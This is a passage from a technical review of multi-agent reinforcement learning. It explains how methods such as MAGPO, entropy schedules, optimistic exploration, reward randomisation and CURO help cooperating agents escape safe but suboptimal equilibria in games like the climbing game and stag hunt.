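Partial observation causes a loss that commitment can't fix. In the earlier example of a prize behind one of two doors, suppose agent 1 can't signal where the prize is and agent 2 can leave both doors closed for a reward of 0. A controller with both agents' observations always opens the right door. Agent 2 can't see where the prize is, so if it copies the controller, it opens each door half the time, for an average reward of -5. It would do better to leave both closed, but the controller never does this, so agent 2 has no example to copy. TAD's guarantee of optimality doesn't extend to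 such tasks.

### Keeping the teacher within reach

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, try to prevent this kind of loss by keeping the joint policy close to what separate agents can do. They illustrate the problem with three agents whose numbers must add up to 10. A joint policy might have the first agent choose 3 or 4 at random, the second choose 3, and the third choose whatever brings the total to 10. This policy always succeeds, but agents that copy their parts of it independently succeed only half the time.

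Their method, MAGPO, trains an autoregressive guider together with independent learners and repeats four steps:

1. The guider acts in the environment and collects data.
2. A reinforcement-learning update improves the guider.
3. The learners move as close as possible to the improved guider.
4. The guider resets to the learners' joint policy.

Li, Xie and Lu prove that the learners' return never falls when every agent sees the full state and the updates are exact. They also show that the learners' updates are equivalent to sequential updates like HAPPO's, although all agents can update in parallel and share a network. The guarantee therefore does not determine which equilibrium the team reaches.

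The reset can also undo progress towards a better equilibrium. Suppose both agents in the climbing game play A 1% of the time and B otherwise. The exact guider update multiplies each joint action's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales the results. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the probabilities change as follows:

| | (A, A) | One plays A, the other B | (B, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.010% | 1.98% | 98.01% |
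| Improved guider | 0.015% | 0.05% | 99.93% |
| Closest independent learners | 0.000006% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

The guider makes (A, A) more likely because it can reduce the probability of mismatched actions without also reducing that of (A, A). The learners can avoid mismatches only by playing A less often, so their chance of playing (A, A) falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 16 million. The guider then resets to the learners' policy. Without the reset, (A, A) would become more likely than (B, B) under the guider after 23 such updates.

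A step size above about 2.3 would make (A, A) the better target for the learners too, but such a large step could make training unstable in bigger tasks. TAD avoids this problem by waiting until the joint policy is complete, but it may learn a policy that separate agents can't carry out.

Li, Xie and Lu tested MAGPO on 43 tasks in six environments. It consistently beat strong methods with separate policies, and it matched or beat methods whose agents still coordinate centrally when they act. This is good evidence that a guider can improve separate policies in general. Starting MAGPO near (B, B) and varying the step size and how often the guider resets could test whether the guider also helps a team leave a safe equilibrium.

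## Changing exploration, rewards or the order of tasks

A team can learn the value of its best joint action only if the agents sometimes try it together. Designers can encourage this by changing how the agents explore, altering the rewards during training, or starting with an easier version of the task. Simply making the agents act more randomly often makes the problem worse. Altering the rewards has worked better, but the designers have to know which rewards to alter.

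Figures for the matrix games again come directly from the payoffs unless the text names a source.

### Why more randomness can make matters worse

If agent 2 in the climbing game plays A 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C, agent 1 does best with A. But if agent 2 makes half of its choices uniformly at random and the rest as before, it plays A only 57% of the time and B 22%. Agent 1 then does better with C and moves away from the optimum.

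Some randomness is still necessary, because agents that rarely play A almost never play it together. But the randomness that produces (A, A) also produces (A, B) and (B, A), which each give a reward of -30. Christianos and colleagues attribute the usual failure to early training, when nearly uniform policies make the safe action look best. The policies are often nearly uniform because a bonus for randomness dominates the update.

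### Entropy bonuses and their schedules

The usual bonus is the policy's entropy multiplied by a coefficient. A common schedule starts with a large coefficient and lowers it during training. Christianos and colleagues used these settings for Pareto-AC:

| Task | Initial coefficient | Final coefficient | Share of training over which it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, two agents | 20 | 0.1 | 80% |
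| Climbing, probably three agents | 4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Penalty, k = -100 | 4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Boulder Push | 0.8 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Foraging, two agents | 0.8 | 0.02 | 80% |
| Foraging, three agents | 0.8 | 0.02 | 100% |

(The paper omits the number of agents from one climbing column's label.) According to the paper, starting with a high coefficient and reducing it helped, but the paper reports no comparison with other schedules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

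The payoffs suggest that the same bonus does different things in different algorithms. With a coefficient of 20 and unscaled rewards, exact updates in the climbing game settle at these probabilities:

| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays C | Both play A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 28% | 45% | 8% |
| Pareto-AC with an accurate critic | 38% | 30% | 15% |

While the coefficient is large, both teams keep trying (A, A). As it falls, each agent concentrates on the action it already values most. This is A under Pareto-AC, but under ordinary policy gradient it is C at first, and slowly reducing the coefficient to 0.1 ends at (B, B). A large initial coefficient therefore provides Pareto-AC's critic with samples of the optimum, but it doesn't correct the values that lead MAPPO away from it.

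In the penalty game, by contrast, with k = -100 and a coefficient of 4, exact updates from uniform policies lead each agent to play B 83% of the time and A and C about 8% each, but this resting point is unstable. If agent 1 plays A slightly more often than C, agent 2 does better by favouring C over A, which gives agent 1 more reason to favour A over C. As they specialise, they stop receiving -100, and the reward of 10 starts to outweigh the safe 2. They end up playing (A, C) about 81% of the time, and lowering the coefficient brings this close to 100%.

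By this calculation, the agents can escape B when the coefficient is between about 0.4 and 25. Below 0.4, they play A and C too rarely for a chance imbalance to grow.

This may explain why MAPPO solved the penalty game at k = -100 for Christianos and colleagues but not in the 2021 benchmark. They give initial coefficients of 0.8 and 1.5 for their actor-critic methods, and their settings for Pareto-AC go up to 20, all above 0.4. If the benchmark used a much smaller bonus, its agents would have stayed at B. The calculation is also consistent with MAPPO's failure in the climbing game in both papers. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but a few short runs of MAPPO with different coefficients would be enough to do so.

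### Noise, shared variation and counting

General exploration methods encourage agents to vary their behaviour without indicating which variations are worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues tested two of them on the repeated matrix games. NA-MAPPO adds Gaussian noise to MAPPO's advantages. MAVEN is a Q-learning method whose joint values depend on an extra hidden variable, meant to help the agents coordinate their exploration.

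Both methods got the same scores as MAPPO. They scored 175 in the climbing game, and in the penalty game they scored 250 at k = 0 and 50 at every penalty from -25 to -100.

NA-MAPPO's failure is easy to explain if the noise averages zero whatever the agent does. Writing the noise as $\xi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A + \xi)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[A\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\bigr].$$

The average update is therefore unchanged, and C keeps its 10-point lead over A. Noise could still push both agents towards A, but it could equally push them towards B. MAVEN's failure is more surprising, since the game requires coordinated variation. It is unclear from the scores alone whether its agents rarely tried (A, A) together or tried it and failed to learn from it.

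A third method, CMAE, counts how often the team has visited each part of a simplified state space and trains a separate exploration policy to reach rarely visited parts. It did better on a different task, the penalised version of Push-Box, where it and the optimistic method OptiMAPPO both reached the optimal return of 1.6, while MAPPO got 0.

Counting states suits Push-Box because a successful joint push moves the box, which creates a new state, so agents that seek new states learn to cooperate. In a matrix game, every joint action leads back to the same state, so state counts can't guide exploration. CMAE also stored its values in a table, and Zhao and colleagues note that its complexity grows exponentially, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform on large tasks.

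These methods make agents optimistic about what the team has not yet seen, whereas overcoming relative overgeneralisation requires optimism about what their partners will do. Suppose every joint action in the climbing game gets a novelty bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries. After 1,000 tries of each joint action, every bonus is about 0.3, and agent 1 still values A 10 points below C when it averages over a random partner's actions. An agent that was optimistic about its partner would keep valuing A at 11, however many failed attempts it had recorded.

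### Exploring towards the best recorded return

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses optimism about partners only in the exploration rule. Each agent has its usual value network and a second, optimistic one. With probability $1-\epsilon$, the agent takes the action with the highest ordinary value. Otherwise, it favours actions with high optimistic values instead of choosing uniformly at random, as in standard ε-greedy exploration.

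In the idealised version, the optimistic estimate $f(a)$ never falls, as in distributed Q-learning. Zhang and colleagues prove that it converges to the highest return the action can produce. Their proof also gives a limit on the expected shortfall after $t$ tries,

$$\bigl(f_{\max} - f_0\bigr)(1 - c\lambda)^t,$$

where $f_0$ is the initial estimate, $f_{\max}$ the highest return, $\lambda$ the learning rate and $c$ the probability that the partners do their part. With a learning rate of 0.1 and partners that cooperate a third of the time, 100 tries reduce the limit to 3% of its initial value. If they cooperate 1% of the time, 90% of it remains. The method therefore has to start working before the partners have given up on the good action.

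One test of optimistic exploration on relative overgeneralisation used a matrix game that gives a reward of 8 if both agents choose A, -12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. With a uniformly random partner, A averages -5.33 and each of the other actions averages -4. The Q-learning methods VDN and QMIX both failed to find the optimum on their own, but each found it when combined with optimistic exploration.

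This trap is much milder than the one in the climbing game. An agent prefers A once its partner plays A more than 37.5% of the time, and a partner choosing uniformly already plays it 33.3% of the time. Even in the hardest matrix tested, where the optimum gives a reward of 4, the threshold is only 42.9%. In the climbing game, it is 65.1% for agent 1 when its partner plays the other two actions equally often.

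The stronger evidence comes from a predator-prey game in which at least two predators must attempt a capture together to earn a reward of 10. With a penalty of -2 for a lone attempt, VDN learned to hunt but QMIX did not, and at -4 both failed. The versions with optimistic exploration succeeded at both penalties. Zhang and colleagues also tested QMIX at -4 with three other kinds of exploration: standard ε-greedy, noise added to the action values, and a curiosity reward for poorly predicted returns. In all three cases, the return ended at zero and the predators did nothing.

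The method has an advantage when rewards are random. A lucky return can make the optimistic network favour a poor action, but this error doesn't directly enter the ordinary values the agent finally uses to choose actions, so the main harm is usually wasted exploration.

The paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether this would help actor-critic teams. MAPPO is designed for data from its current policies. If agents explored with different probabilities and the algorithm fully reweighted the data to correct for this, agent 1's update would again reflect how its partner currently behaves, removing the advantage of having partners that try A more often. Correcting only for each agent's own choices would keep that advantage, but the update would no longer be the ordinary policy gradient.

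### Exploring without lowering the team's return

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that novelty rewards can distract agents from the task. Its method, EFXplorer, increases exploration only while the team maintains its task return. It works with both MAPPO and IPPO.

For each action, EFXplorer takes the smaller of the task advantage and the amount by which the agent's novelty reward exceeds a target. A large novelty reward therefore can't compensate for a loss on the task. The target rises only after episodes whose return exceeds a running measure of past returns.

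This is a sensible way to protect cooperation that already works, but poorly suited to leaving a safe equilibrium. At (B, B), agent 1's first attempt at A has a task advantage of about -37. This is the smaller value however novel the attempt is, so the update discourages A, as MAPPO's would. EFXplorer does allow temporary losses within an episode if the expected return justifies them. In one test, agents made short detours to avoid colliding in a narrow corridor. Leaving (B, B) is harder because the expected return itself has to fall before it can rise.

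The experiments don't show whether the method reduces relative overgeneralisation. Son and colleagues report higher returns than strong baselines in simulated combat, robot coordination and navigation, with five seeds per method. These benchmarks test cooperation in general and were not built around a known safe equilibrium. In the corridor task, simply adding the novelty reward to MAPPO's task reward worked with a weight of 0.1 but did worse with 0.02 or 1. The gains may therefore come only from better control of exploration.

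### How rarely policy gradient finds the stag

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, leave exploration alone and change the payoffs. They start from a theorem about the stag hunt. Let each agent receive $a$ if both play A and $d$ if both play B. If they differ, the agent that plays B receives $b$ and the one that plays A receives $c$. Define

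$$\rho = \frac{a-b}{d-c},$$

which compares what an agent gains from cooperating with a willing partner with what it loses if the partner is unwilling. If $\rho$ is below 1 and each agent's initial probability of A is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, policy gradient reaches (A, A) with probability at most

$$\frac{2\rho + \rho^2}{1 + 2\rho + \rho^2}.$$

The limit follows from the preference threshold. An agent prefers A only if its partner plays A with probability above $1/(1+\rho)$. If both agents start below that threshold, both move towards B. The probability that both start below it is $1/(1+\rho)^2$, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

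The true chance is lower still, because one agent above the threshold is often not enough. The next table uses $a = 4$, $b = 3$ and $d = 1$, as Tang and colleagues do. The last column assumes that gradient ascent adjusts the two probabilities directly with equal step sizes:

| c | Partner must play A more than | Limit from the theorem | Calculated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| -5 | 85.7% | 26.5% | 4.1% |
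| -20 | 95.5% | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| -50 | 98.1% | 3.8% | 0.074% |
| -100 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 0.019% |

At $c = -100$, a team would need about 5,200 random restarts on average to find the better equilibrium. Tang and colleagues also ran PPO ten times on each of these games. PPO rarely reached (A, A), and reached it less often as the penalty grew.

Giving both agents the sum of their rewards would solve this game. At $c = -100$ the sums are 8 for (A, A), 2 for (B, B) and -97 for a mismatch, so an agent prefers A when its partner plays A more than 48.5% of the time. Teams that start at 50% therefore move towards A, as the rule for two-action shared-reward games implies. Shared rewards were not enough in the longer games that Tang and colleagues tested.

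### Training on altered payoffs

Reward randomisation trains separate teams on games with different payoffs, scores them on the original game and keeps the best. It then retrains that team's critic on the original rewards and fine-tunes the policies.

A second theorem covers the stag hunt when all four payoffs are drawn uniformly between -1 and 1. Under this theorem, $N$ altered games produce (A, A) at least once with probability at least $1 - 0.6^N$, or 99.4% for ten games. Counting the cases directly gives a slightly lower figure for ten games, 99.1%. In a quarter of draws, A is better whatever the partner does. In another quarter, each agent does better by matching its partner, and by symmetry half of these runs end at (A, A). The chance per game is therefore 37.5%. By either calculation, the success rate no longer depends on how severe the original penalty was.

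A team that has nearly settled at (A, A) stays there during fine-tuning because (A, A) is also a strict equilibrium of the original game.

In larger tasks there are too many rewards to randomise one by one. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known events, and randomise only the weights. In their grid game Monster-Hunt, two agents receive 5 each for catching a monster together, an agent loses 2 for meeting it alone, and an apple gives 2. Changing these weights to 5, 0 and 0, for example, removes the penalty and the distraction of apples. Teams trained with such weights often learned to stand together and wait for the monster. After fine-tuning, the agents first met each other and then chased the monster together, which was faster than waiting.

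The full method reached the highest return in Monster-Hunt, beating ordinary policy gradient, a count-based bonus, MAVEN and a population of policies trained in parallel on the original rewards. That population contained as many policies as reward randomisation used, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain.

The results were similar in a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, where cells grow by eating smaller ones:

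| Average reward | Standard rules | No penalty for losing mass |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel training on original rewards | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Novelty bonus | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best team trained on altered rewards | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| The same team after fine-tuning | 4.3 | 8.9 |

All these experiments used only three seeds and gave the agents separate rewards. They are good evidence that altered payoffs can lead agents out of stag-hunt traps, but not direct evidence about shared-reward games with three or more actions.

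### CURO: starting with a milder penalty

A curriculum changes the payoffs in a chosen direction instead of at random. Shi, Liu and Peng (2022), in *CURO*, reduce the penalty for failed coordination and leave the rest of the task unchanged. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train on the target task and confirm that the team fails.
2. List versions of the reward with penalties from mildest to harshest.
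3. Train on the mildest version until learning settles.
4. Carry over what the team has learned and train on the target task.
5. If the return is still poor, train on the next version, starting from the previous one's result, and try the target again.

The climbing game shows why this can work. With zeros in place of the two -30 entries, exact policy gradient from uniform policies ends at (A, A). Once the -30 entries are restored, A remains each agent's best action as long as its partner plays it at least 77% of the time. If exploration restarts from scratch at that point, the agents will play randomly again, now with the full penalty. Shi and colleagues avoid this in their Q-learning version by continuing the exploration schedule across tasks.

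CURO-QMIX transfers both the value network and the replay buffer to the next task, while HAPPO and HATRPO have no replay buffer and transfer only networks. Shi and colleagues found that transferring the buffer as well as the network improved QMIX's performance in two predator-prey tasks and reduced its variation between runs on two StarCraft maps. They argue that the stored successes stop the values from changing too much when the harsher task begins. The old samples still contain the milder penalties, so for a while they lead QMIX to underestimate the penalty for failed attempts.

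In the easier predator-prey task, eight predators faced a penalty of -2 for trying to capture prey alone. CURO-QMIX solved this task, as did WQMIX, which gives good joint actions more weight, while QMIX and QPLEX failed. When each capture required three predators and the team grew to 16, only CURO-QMIX succeeded. It also won nearly every game on four StarCraft maps with an added penalty for losing units. WQMIX did so on one map, and the other two methods learned nothing useful on any map.

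The evidence for actor-critic methods comes from simulated robots whose parts are separate agents. Shi and colleagues multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 30 in three tasks and by 100 in a fourth. Their curriculum began with the normal penalty. With the curriculum, HATRPO improved greatly in all four tasks, while HAPPO improved in most but not on a running robot with six agents.

These robot results show that a curriculum can help on-policy training succeed despite a harsh penalty. They are weaker evidence about relative overgeneralisation, because a single controller moving the whole robot might also learn to stand still if the penalty for stumbling backwards were 30 times as large. Running the same curriculum with a single controller would show whether the failure comes from relative overgeneralisation or from the penalty alone.

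The curricula were also very short. One milder task with no penalty was enough for predator-prey and StarCraft, and only HATRPO on a walking robot used two milder tasks. The learning curves include the steps spent on these tasks. A designer who doesn't know which penalty will work must also spend training steps on the failed run on the target task and on any milder versions that don't help.

### What the designer has to know

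The methods replace some of the agents' search with knowledge about the task, and they need different amounts of it:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Entropy schedule | The scale of the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten requires a coefficient ten times larger |
| CMAE | A simplified state space in which cooperation leads to new states |
| Optimistic ε-greedy | Returns that identify good actions despite chance, and partners that still cooperate sometimes |
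| EFXplorer | A description of each agent's own state, and a task return worth preserving |
| Reward randomisation | The events that make up the reward, and a way to score teams on the original task |
| CURO | The part of the reward that punishes failed coordination |

CURO needs the most specific knowledge about the task. Shi and colleagues name its dependence on an explicit penalty as a main limitation. In a game without penalties, such as Wei and Luke's, a designer could lower the rewards for the safe actions instead, but would need to know which actions are safe.

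Reward randomisation can work when we don't know which reward causes the trap, but the search becomes harder as the number of events grows. If a draw is useful only when every weight has the right sign, one draw in eight succeeds with three weights and one in 1,024 with ten.

Both methods also depend on the trap being in the reward signal. If two robots drop a crate and break it, the crate stays broken even if the penalty is smaller, and the episode may end before they can try again. Designers would then also have to change the simulator, for example by making the crate unbreakable early in training.
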